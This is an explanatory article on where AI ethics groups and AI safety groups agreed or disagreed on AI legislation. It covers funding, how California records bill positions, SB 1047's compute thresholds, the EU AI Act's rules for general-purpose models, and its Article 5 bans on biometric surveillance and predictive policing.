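# AI legislation on which ethics and safety groups aligned or split, from the EU AI Act to SB 1047 and later state bills

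## The two kinds of organization and how their positions on a bill are recorded

Since 2021, lawmakers in the European Union, the US Congress and the US states have written a large body of legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). Two kinds of nonprofit from outside the industry have lobbied on it. AI ethics organizations, which include civil-rights and digital-rights groups with an AI program, work on harms already occurring, such as discriminatory hiring software, surveillance, the abuse of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. AI safety organizations work on catastrophic risks from more advanced systems, including, at the extreme, human extinction. Letters, committee files and public statements show, with some gaps, which groups backed which laws.

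The labels "ethics" and "safety" are rough, but the division between the two camps is real. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts the labels "for the sake of convenience" and notes that some people put alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on human values, in a third camp. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found only fragile links between the two research fields, and in 2023 the camps quarrelled in public over warnings of human extinction from AI.

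### The two camps and their money

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group founded in 2017, is a clear case of an AI ethics organization. Its stated concerns are commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies and a lack of public accountability. It refuses corporate donations and relies on foundation grants. In 2026 it received $500,000 from a pooled fund called Humanity AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Three other ethics groups received the same amount: the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which supports community-driven research; the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group; and TechEquity, which presses the technology industry over its economic effects. Ten foundations back the fund, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. The fund's total commitment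 is $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. A grant from the fund does not by itself show that a group is an ethics organization, since the Council on Foreign Relations also received one.

On the safety side, the Center for AI Safety describes its mission in *Help us mitigate AI risks* as reducing societal-scale risk from AI. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, mostly frames its work in terms of national security, with priorities such as chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware and malicious use. US tax law caps lobbying by ordinary charities, but the Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) organization, which has no such cap.

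Much of the Center's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It recommended $5.16 million for the Center in November 2022 and then, in *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, a parting $1.87 million to cover about a year of operations. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes the foundation as by far the biggest funder in the field.

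The Future of Life Institute, another safety organization, has a different main donor. Its *Finances* page lists Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as its largest donor by far. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, has also donated and sits on its board. The Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities. Some of the same donors have also funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety group. MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*, shows $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, $5.4 million from Buterin and $1.6 million from Tallinn.

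On this evidence, the safety camp relies on a few very large donors, while a wider set of foundations funds the ethics camp. Both camps receive money from technology fortunes, which for the ethics camp include those of Omidyar and Packard. AI Now and the Future of Life Institute both turn down money from AI companies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) leaves open how much funding contributes to the split between the two camps.

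### Groups that fit neither label

Several of the busiest groups are bridging organizations, which work on both sets of concerns or belong clearly to neither camp. Encode is the hardest to place. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was a high-school student. It first dealt with AI in criminal justice and surveillance, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile on a conservative watchdog site. Encode now warns of harm to children, the erosion of liberty, bioweapons, and AI that escapes human control. Encode's *Donate* page lists the Archewell and Heising-Simons foundations and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), however, Revanur described the aim as building "power for the cause of AI safety", and a reader could reasonably place Encode in the safety camp because of that remark. Either way, a bill supported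 only by Encode and safety organizations does not show an alliance between safety and ethics groups.

Economic Security California Action came to AI from economic policy. Economic Security California's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* describes its main work as guaranteed income, tax credits and fighting monopolies. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of a bill on very large AI models, quotes a letter in which the group objected that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and large models. The group also works on some of the ethics camp's issues. The page *Economic Security Project Action* in the legislative database CalMatters Digital Democracy shows that it supported AB 1018, on automated decision systems, and testified on SB 53, on large AI developers. A policy paper from its parent organization covers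 worker surveillance and digital price-gouging, according to Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026).

Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families and campaigns for children's safety online, also works outside its main subject, and its head of AI praised SB 53 in a press release from Encode (2025). The Future Society is a nonprofit that works on AI governance in general. Unions represent their members on jobs, pay and conditions, whatever the technology, so they can take positions on either kind of bill. Official summaries of their role are worth checking. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 opens by mentioning support from "labor organizations", but its list of supporters includes only one, a district council of ironworkers.

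### Rules for uses and rules for models

An AI law has to define what makes a company subject to its duties. Legislators have mostly chosen either how a system is used or how large or capable its underlying model is.

AB 2930, a 2024 California bill, would have regulated automated decision tools based on how they were used. A company that relied on one for a consequential decision about a person, such as hiring, would have had to assess the tool's impact every year and notify the person at or before the time of the decision. The size of the software did not matter, so a résumé filter that ran on a laptop could fall under the bill. Restrictions on police face recognition also depend on how the technology is used.

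SB 1047, from the same year, based its duties on the model itself. The version of March 20, 2024 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that would probably perform as well on common benchmarks. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to certify that it could rule out certain hazardous capabilities, such as help with weapons that cause mass casualties or with cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer who could not certify this would have needed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. These duties did not depend on how customers later used the model, for example to screen job applicants. The bill also included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and rules on fair and transparent pricing of computing power and models. Economic Security California Action argued for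 the pricing rules in its letter, which shows that a model-based bill can win support from a group that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Two compute thresholds recur in these laws. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many tasks) poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. US state bills on frontier models, the most capable and costly ones, have generally used 10^26. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

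operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens. To reach 10^26, its developer could make both the model and the text a little over three times larger.

SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster can be used to convert these thresholds into training time. It required a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips at 10^15 each. At that peak, 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days. Real training runs might reach 40% of the peak, so 10^26 operations would take about 29 days and 10^25 about three. In its letter on the bill, Encode Justice estimated that a model above the 10^26 threshold would cost at least $100 million and wrote that none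 yet existed in public.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and it has become a less accurate one. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed on X that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, thought that the largest Claude models may well have used more. Even so, a law with a 10^26 threshold would miss several frontier models of 2026 unless it also had something like SB 1047's benchmark clause. Some of those models may still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

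### How a position gets on the record

California's legislature keeps a detailed public record of who supports and opposes a bill, but it uses the word "sponsor" differently from Congress. In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. In California, that legislator is called the author, and the sponsor is the person or group that brought the idea or the wording, as Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. Sponsorship is the strongest sign of commitment in the record, but a bill with no named sponsor may still have had one. Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* reported in 2013 that legislative staff failed to flag some sponsored bills and that some lawmakers were reluctant to call their bills sponsored.

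Other groups send letters. A letter can support a bill, oppose it, support it if amended or oppose it unless amended, and each committee has its own rules about which of these positions its staff will print. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, in its *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition and leaves "support if amended" off the list. The California Senate Human Services Committee prints neither of these conditional positions, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prints no positions at all. Under the privacy committee's rule, if two groups want the same change to a bill, the one that wrote "support if amended" is left off the list and the one that wrote "oppose unless amended" appears as an opponent, so anyone who reads only the list will see more conflict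 than there was.

A position recorded simply as support or opposition can also hide a group's views on parts of a bill. The SB 1047 analysis lists the Future of Life Institute as a supporter, but staff quoted at length its warning that private donations to CalCompute could let large technology companies capture the project. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill but praised CalCompute. Readers outside the Capitol often depend on such excerpts because California law requires committee analyses to be published online, but not the letters behind them. According to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 2063* (2026), a pending bill would extend the requirement to letters on bills introduced from the 2027–28 session on.

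Each position also applies to a particular version of the bill. The 41 supporters and nine opponents in that analysis took their positions on SB 1047 as it stood on March 20, 2024, so the list is not a reliable record of their views on later drafts. When legislators amend a bill, some groups change sides and others never send a new letter. The Human Services Committee requires a new letter after a substantial amendment, and without updated letters the analysis for the final floor vote omits the names as unverifiable, so a list may shrink because letters are missing. The privacy committee instead assumes that a group's last letter to it still holds, which can keep an opponent on the list after an amendment has satisfied it. That committee may also leave out letters that groups sent only to other committees, to avoid listing a group that has since become neutral.

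A joint letter shows that each signatory accepted its text, but not how much work the signatory put in or whether it would have signed a letter with different reasons. Such letters can have many signatories. Encode counted more than 150 organizations behind five open letters that it led in 2025. At a hearing, a group can give its reasons in its own words and legislators can question them, but only a few witnesses get time to speak. CalMatters Digital Democracy combines testimony and written positions in one searchable table, which displays only the last recorded position, so earlier positions do not appear. Its staff also have to judge which names refer to the same group. For example, the SB 1047 analysis uses the name Economic Security California Action for a co-sponsor in its summary and Economic Security Project Action for the same co-sponsor in its list.

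Brussels and Washington have no such standing lists, and the record there is mainly open letters, public statements and hearing testimony. US federal lobbying disclosures help a little because organizations must name the bills they lobbied on, though they do not have to say which side they took.

A group's absence from the list of supporters and opponents is the hardest thing to interpret. Its letter may have arrived late, gone to the wrong committee or offered only conditional support. The group may have too few staff to follow every bill. The Judiciary Committee wrote of dozens of AI bills before the California legislature in spring 2024, and Encode, an unusually active group, listed ten staff members in 2026, one of them in charge of California policy. A group may also lack the expertise, as when a civil-rights group has nobody who can judge a clause on training compute or a safety group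 has nobody who knows employment law. Or it may not care about the bill. AI Now, DAIR, the Center for Democracy and Technology and TechEquity are absent from both sides of the SB 1047 list, and the list does not show why.

The two camps count as aligned on a law if at least one AI ethics organization and at least one AI safety organization backed the same version of the text. A split requires recorded positions on opposite sides. If only one camp left a record, the other camp's view stays unknown. Bridging organizations, unions and parents' groups count toward neither camp, even if they were prominent in a coalition. Motives are not considered. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties agree on a practical step without sharing the reasons for it. Two groups that support one bill for unrelated reasons have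 reached such an agreement.

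## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2023

In October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, eight European rights groups and the Future of Life Institute signed the same letter about the EU AI Act. They wanted the law to bind the companies that develop general-purpose AI models as well as the businesses that build products on them. Groups from both camps kept pressing for this, mostly in separate documents, until negotiators settled the Act in December 2023. Their other demands were rather different.

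### A draft built around intended uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by the purpose their providers sold them for. It banned a few uses, including some police uses of face recognition, and put most of its duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check training data, document their systems, make human oversight possible and test accuracy.

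This design suits a product with one purpose, but a model that can translate, write poems and rank job applicants has no single purpose, so its developer could sell it without it counting as a high-risk system. If a start-up then turned the model into a résumé filter, the duties would fall on the start-up, which had never seen the training data. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act*, described this as an effective exemption for developers. They pointed to Article 28 of the draft, which implied that developers became responsible only if they substantially modified or adapted a system for a high-risk use. Timing may explain the gap. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, a Le Monde article written with eleven other AI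 specialists, noted that the Commission wrote its draft before such models became powerful and widespread.

The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected Parliament each amend a Commission draft, and all three then negotiate the final text in meetings called trilogues. The Council's November 2022 version, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), explicitly covered general-purpose AI systems. Some high-risk requirements would apply to them, but the Commission would settle how in a later act, after a consultation and an impact assessment, according to SCL's legal news summary, *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 4c of the Council text exempted developers whose instructions ruled out every high-risk use, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

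Parliament adopted its own amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A new Article 28b placed duties directly on developers of foundation models, then the term for large models on which other companies build. Developers would have to reduce risks, give those companies usable documentation and, according to Bengio and colleagues, let independent experts test the models before release and regularly afterwards.

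### The joint letter of October 2022

The letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*, went to members of the European Parliament on 25 October 2022, while the Council was still working on its text. Eight of the ten signatories work on digital or civil rights: Access Now, Bits of Freedom, Electronic Frontier Norway, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Homo Digitalis, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Panoptykon. The other two were the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a general AI governance nonprofit.

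The ten groups asked for "ex-ante" obligations, which developers must meet before their systems go on the market. In practice, the groups wanted the law to treat every general-purpose system as high-risk when its developer released it. However they made a system available, developers would have to meet every requirement in the draft's chapter on high-risk systems, including risk and quality management, data governance, technical documentation, and tests of accuracy and robustness.

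They gave two reasons for starting with the developer. First, a single system can serve as the base for several hundred applications, so a fault in it affects all of them. Second, only a handful of companies made such systems, and all of them had ample money, computing power and research staff. Their customers usually could not change the model and did not know how the developer had designed it.

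Deployers, which the drafts called "users", would keep the duties that depend on the particular use. These included human oversight, logging, documentation and quality management, plus any extra accuracy tests, especially where the developer could not have foreseen the customer's use. In the résumé example, the developer would test the model for religious bias before selling it, and the employer would make sure a person reviewed the rankings.

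The ten groups' letter listed only harms that had already happened. General-purpose systems had spread extremist content, encouraged self-harm, shown bias against Muslims and revealed personal data. Most of the evidence in the footnotes concerned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The letter did not mention weapons, loss of control or extinction. The sentence closest to the safety camp's usual subject was about the trend towards "more general and capable systems".

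Even so, the Future of Life Institute probably did more than sign the letter. The letter's definition of a general-purpose system cites a paper co-written by Risto Uuk, who later wrote the Institute's position on the Act with Mark Brakel (Brakel and Uuk 2023, *FLI Position Paper*). That position divides the duties between developers and deployers in almost the same words as the letter. Either the Institute supplied the passage in 2022 or it later reused wording it approved of.

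By the standard set out earlier, the letter is a clear case of alignment, though the safety side of it consists of one organization.

### The April 2023 brief and its signatories

Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues published their brief on general-purpose AI the following April. Its eight authors included an independent researcher and people from AI Now, DAIR, the Mozilla Foundation, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and Yale. Sarah Myers West of AI Now said in an interview that the discussions behind the brief had begun before ChatGPT came out (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*). By her account, then, the work did not begin as the ethics camp's reply to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which was published three weeks before the brief and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

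Gebru and colleagues accepted the core of the October demand and argued for it in more detail. They wrote that some harms start in the model. If the training text contains hateful or private material, the model may reproduce it, and a business that adapts the model for customer service cannot reliably remove the problem. They also wrote that the way a developer gathers data can itself be a harm, such as when it scrapes people's photographs from the web without consent. They argued that rules starting only at the application stage would let developers profit from distant uses without being responsible for these harms. Mehtab Khan of Yale, a co-author, told Hendrix that if a model imitates musicians, a regulator would need to look at which recordings the developer collected and on what licence terms, long before anyone released a song.

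They objected most sharply to Article 4c. They argued that a line in the instructions excluding high-risk uses would act as a standard legal disclaimer and move all liability to smaller firms that lacked the access or resources to find the faults. They compared the disclaimer to online privacy notices, which companies rely on and few people understand.

They wanted to keep the Council's broad definition and warned against a law written for chatbots. They pointed to other systems it should cover, such as face recognition sold through cloud services, models that predict health risks from hospital records, and statistical tools that public agencies might adapt to allocate welfare benefits. They also worried that a law endorsing a narrow benchmark could turn scrutiny into a "superficial checkbox exercise", because a face-recognition system can score well overall and still fail more often on people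 from racial minorities. They wanted civil society and independent researchers to help decide what counted as adequate evaluation.

No safety organization signed the brief as an institution. The nine institutional signatories included AI Now, DAIR, Mozilla, AlgorithmWatch and Data & Society, a New York research institute, and the rest were university centres and smaller groups. The 55 individual signatories, not counting the eight authors, included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, six researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and four people from The Future Society. Their signatures do not commit their employers, but they show that several people whose work focuses on catastrophic risk were willing to sign an argument about hate speech, privacy and corporate liability.

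No one from the Future of Life Institute signed, but the Institute's paper three months later also called for a broad definition, binding duties on developers and the removal of Article 4c.

The dispute over the pause letter hardly affected this agreement. Hendrycks and Matthias Spielkamp, the founder of AlgorithmWatch, both signed the brief, although AlgorithmWatch declined to support the letter. The Berlin-based group, which investigates automated decisions, explained why in the statement announcing its support for the brief. Spielkamp said that horror scenarios about AI served to distract from harms that needed attention now. Angela Müller, the group's head of policy, argued that a pause would do nothing about effects already in motion and would strengthen a private monopoly over what counts as ethical AI. Besides bias, the group objected to the exploitation of workers in poorer countries,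 energy use and the concentration of the market. In the Mozilla Foundation's announcement, Mark Surman likewise spoke of being "distracted by hype".

### Where the camps' demands differed

Brakel and Uuk's July 2023 paper shows the overlap between ethics and safety arguments. They wrote that general-purpose systems amplify discrimination and could also help small groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. For the discrimination point, they cited research led by Abubakar Abid on how language models associate Muslims with violence. The October letter and the April brief also rely on work by Abid's team.

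Both camps asked for a wide definition. Gebru and colleagues feared that the law would otherwise miss older, more mundane tools, while Brakel and Uuk feared that it would miss future systems that might plan over long periods or act in the world, for example by synthesizing dangerous chemicals. In principle, a definition broad enough for one camp would also satisfy the other.

The Institute also wanted controls that were not requested in either the October letter or the April brief, including "know your customer" checks, a practice borrowed from banking. A developer would ask its business customers how they planned to use the model, check periodically that they were doing so, and cut off access if they created a risk. This could conflict with the ethics camp's concern about corporate power, because large developers would supervise smaller firms. Brakel and Uuk recognized part of this problem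 and proposed limits to prevent developers from using the checks to extract competitors' information.

The other was third-party certification. Accredited auditors would have to test a general-purpose system for dangerous capabilities, usefulness as a weapon, unethical behaviour and risks to society, and approve it before it could go on sale. This is more specific than anything in the April brief, and could conflict with the brief's warning about narrow tests, depending on which tests the auditors used.

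The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) also called for outside assessment, so the demand was not exclusive to safety groups. It compared foundation models with the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States. Ada is a research institute in London and Brussels and fits the bridging category best. Its briefing for the trilogues combined rights for people affected by AI decisions, such as complaints and explanations, with a duty on developers to notify regulators when they start large training runs and to disclose the computing power used.

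The disagreement over open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download and adapt, did not divide ethics groups from safety groups. Ada wanted no open-source exemption for foundation models. In *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, also written for the trilogues, Mozilla asked negotiators to account for the special nature and benefits of open-source development. Brakel and Uuk's proposed definition explicitly covered open-source software, which put the Future of Life Institute closer to Ada's position than Mozilla was.

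### The attempt to replace binding rules with codes of conduct

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and looked for a compromise between the two texts. In October it circulated a plan with three tiers. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes the plan as placing transparency duties on all foundation models and more on "very capable" ones. Tiers already had support among nonprofits. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) had set out a tiered scheme four weeks earlier, though that does not show where Spain got its plan.

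In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to return the Act to its 2021 approach. They argued in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), that risk lies in applications and not in the technology, so the Act should regulate general-purpose systems in use and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They opposed a two-tier approach. Developers would have to produce a model card, a document stating such things as the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches, the EU could consider a sanctions system after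 an observation period and another impact assessment.

Industry lobbied in the same direction. In a joint letter of 23 November, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and its co-signatories asked for rules focused on sharing information and cooperating along the supply chain. They objected that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact".

Many groups responded within about two weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) rebutted the three governments' case point by point. The Institute argued that a model is a product like others because developers already charge for access to it. It said codes of conduct have no legal force, and that the Commission had been powerless when X (formerly Twitter) left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. It also noted that many companies already published model cards, which rested on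 the developer's own assessment. The Institute again made both safety and ethics arguments, warning that a foundation model might give instructions for building weapons or spreading pathogens, and that biased training data would lead to discrimination whatever a customer did later.

The Institute's arguments were fairer than its description of the paper. It wrote that the three governments proposed to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely", but they had proposed a very weak rule, a mandatory model card with sanctions as a distant possibility.

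ControlAI, a safety group that campaigns against the development of AI more intelligent than humanity, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models, and more than 80% wanted the companies that make them to be liable for damage, according to Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*. ControlAI later listed the defeat of the exemption as an achievement in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*. The exemption did fail, but there is no good way to isolate ControlAI's part in that, because Parliament had already voted overwhelmingly for binding rules, Spain was working for a compromise that kept them, and many other groups were lobbying for the same result.

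Rights groups had their own reasons for opposing the proposal. In *EU: France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations* (2023), Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, accused the three governments of bowing to the technology industry. The rest of her statement is almost entirely about uses of AI: welfare decisions, policing, borders and face recognition. Amnesty had been working on those issues in a coalition led by EDRi, and it seems to have feared that a fight over foundation models would stop the whole Act from passing, including its bans. In Italy, a digital-rights campaign called Don't Spy EU urged the government to drop the proposal and asked why it would side with France and Germany. *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), from the digital policy think tank Open Future, called a failure to set mandatory rules for foundation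 models a gross mistake.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues warned the three leaders, in AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), that companies left to write their own rules might put profit before public safety. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, they recognized that the proposed codes might be mandatory, but they argued that even mandatory codes would be inadequate. In the Le Monde article, published the next day, Bengio and colleagues stressed disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, and argued that without regulation European manufacturers would be legally responsible for other companies' unreliable models. Raja Chatila, a robotics professor in Paris, signed the Le Monde article, the AI4People letter and the April brief.

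Most of these were parallel efforts. The closest to a joint campaign was a letter at the end of November in which researchers, think tanks and civil society organizations backed the Spanish plan. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, signed the letter and quoted from it in *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023). The signatories stressed developers' responsibilities and the need to protect smaller firms, according to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023), a summary on an independent site about the Act.

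The signatories of the October letter, Gebru and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the scientists in Le Monde all used the argument about smaller firms. They could make it without taking a view on whether discrimination or catastrophe was the bigger problem. It also addressed the interests of European business, which the three governments had used to justify their paper.

### The final rules and whose demands survived

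Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, asks whether the agreement departed from the original risk-based design. It did for the most capable models, whose developers now have duties that apply however customers use the models.

The Act sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

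A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the upper tier, but its developer can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or market reach. The threshold gave regulators something to measure, which DIGITALEUROPE had said they lacked. The October letter, the April brief, and Brakel and Uuk's paper contained no request for a compute threshold. Ada's proposal on notice of large training runs came closest to one.

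| Demand | October 2022 letter | Gebru and colleagues | Brakel and Uuk | Ada Lovelace Institute | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on developers | Yes, all the high-risk requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in two tiers |
| No escape by disclaimer | Not raised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the duties on models |
| Outside assessment before release | Not raised | Broad scrutiny, method left open | Yes | Yes | Not required |
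| Early notice to regulators | Not raised | Not raised | Yes, of release plans | Yes, of large training runs | Yes, for the upper tier |

The shared demand was only partly met. Developers have binding duties, which they cannot avoid by forbidding high-risk uses in the instructions. But the ten groups of October 2022 had wanted risk management and robustness testing for every general-purpose system, and the Act requires those only for the upper tier. Disclaimers also still have some effect. Under Article 25, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider, and the original provider must normally help with information and access, but not if it clearly stated that nobody should put the system to a high-risk use.

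Ethics groups did well on documentation. The training summary partly addresses the complaint in the April brief about secret data, and developers must record their models' energy consumption, which was one of AlgorithmWatch's concerns. They did less well on scope. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality", which would probably exclude a face-recognition service or a welfare-allocation tool of the kind that worried Gebru and colleagues. Such products can still fall under the rules for high-risk uses.

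The safety camp got a special set of duties for the most capable models, including tests in which evaluators deliberately try to make a model fail. It did not get customer checks or compulsory certification by outside auditors. Ada had also asked for outside assessment, so it lost on that point too. France, Germany and Italy got codes back into the law, but as a way to show compliance with binding duties, which is close to the opposite of what they had proposed.

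On the central question, the two camps wanted the same rule, and their reasons overlapped more than their public quarrels suggested. The safety groups cited discrimination as well as weapons, and the ethics groups had reasons to want duties on developers that did not depend on believing in catastrophe. They disagreed more about how much to add to that rule, and on this the Future of Life Institute was often closer to Ada than Ada was to Mozilla. The Act postponed one possible conflict by defining systemic risk to include threats to both public safety and fundamental rights, and by leaving much of the detail of how developers should assess those risks to a code of practice that had not yet been written.

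## The EU AI Act's bans on biometric surveillance and predictive policing

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the law forbids outright. It attracted far more organizations than the Act's rules on AI models did. Ten groups had signed the October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI, while joint statements demanding more bans in Article 5 drew as many as 150 signatories, nearly all of them rights groups. The Future of Life Institute signed one such statement in November 2021, but its own papers in the following months addressed a different part of the Article, the rules against manipulation.

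### What rights groups wanted to ban

The campaign started in January 2021, before there was a draft of the Act, when EDRi and 61 other organizations, including AI Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty, sent the Commission a letter, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021).

The groups first targeted remote biometric identification, in which software compares faces from, say, street cameras with a database. To find one person, the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past. The groups argued that any such system is mass surveillance by definition and discourages people from exercising their rights. Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by European digital-rights groups, made the fullest case for a ban in *Members of the European Parliament* (2022), a letter from 53 organizations. The letter cited the persecution of Uyghurs in China, the suppression of protests in Russia, Serbia and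 Hong Kong, and wrongful arrests. Its signatories wanted the ban to bind private companies as well as the police. Using face recognition to unlock a phone or pass through a passport gate would have stayed legal, because neither scans a crowd from a distance.

They also wanted the ban to cover searches of recorded footage. Police can use a recording of a demonstration to identify who was there weeks later, so a ban on live scanning alone would protect attendees' anonymity only temporarily.

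The January 2021 signatories objected that crime prediction software reproduces past policing. Police record more crime in communities where they have long concentrated, and a postcode can then stand in for race. The signatories added that such systems undermine the presumption of innocence, because police come to suspect a person based on inferences about a group.

Emotion recognition systems are supposed to detect feelings or mental states from a person's face, voice or body. Border authorities had tested AI lie detectors on applicants, and the signatories wrote that the detectors had no credible scientific basis. Later letters also covered biometric categorization, which sorts people by traits such as race, gender or politics, and software that assigns migrants risk scores or predicts their movements so that authorities can stop them.

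The campaign soon had support from the EU's two data protection bodies, which in 2021 called for bans on all social scoring and on systems that assess the risk of offending, according to EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*. They also criticized the draft's approach to biometric identification in public.

### From four bans to eight

The Commission's April 2021 draft proposed banning four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring by public authorities, and some live biometric identification by police. The police ban had exceptions for finding victims, preventing attacks and tracing suspects. The Reclaim Your Face letter said these exceptions were so wide that the ban "practically provides a legal basis" for scanning that data-protection law should already prevent.

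National governments showed little interest in a wider ban. An early Council draft made none of the improvements to Article 5 that rights groups had asked for, according to a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch. Statewatch, a civil-liberties monitoring group, reported in November 2021 that interior ministries even wanted to let private companies run biometric identification for the police.

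Parliament went much further. Its committees added several bans in May 2023 and the full Parliament adopted them in June, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* reported. Parliament's text also prohibited exporting systems that would be illegal in the EU. Negotiations that autumn removed or narrowed much of this.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | What remains legal |
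|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public | Full ban | Ban on police use | Searches for certain victims, missing people and suspects in listed serious crimes; responses to grave threats |
| Identification from recordings | Ban, except with a judge's approval in serious cases | No ban | Police searches, usually with approval |
| Crime prediction | Ban, including profiling of groups | Ban on predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality | Predictions about places; help with assessing a person already linked to a crime |
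| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education | Police and border use; medical and safety uses at work or school |
| Biometric categorization | Ban on sorting people by sensitive traits | Ban on inferring race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired data, including by police |
| Risk profiling of migrants | No general ban | No general ban | Use under the rules for high-risk systems |

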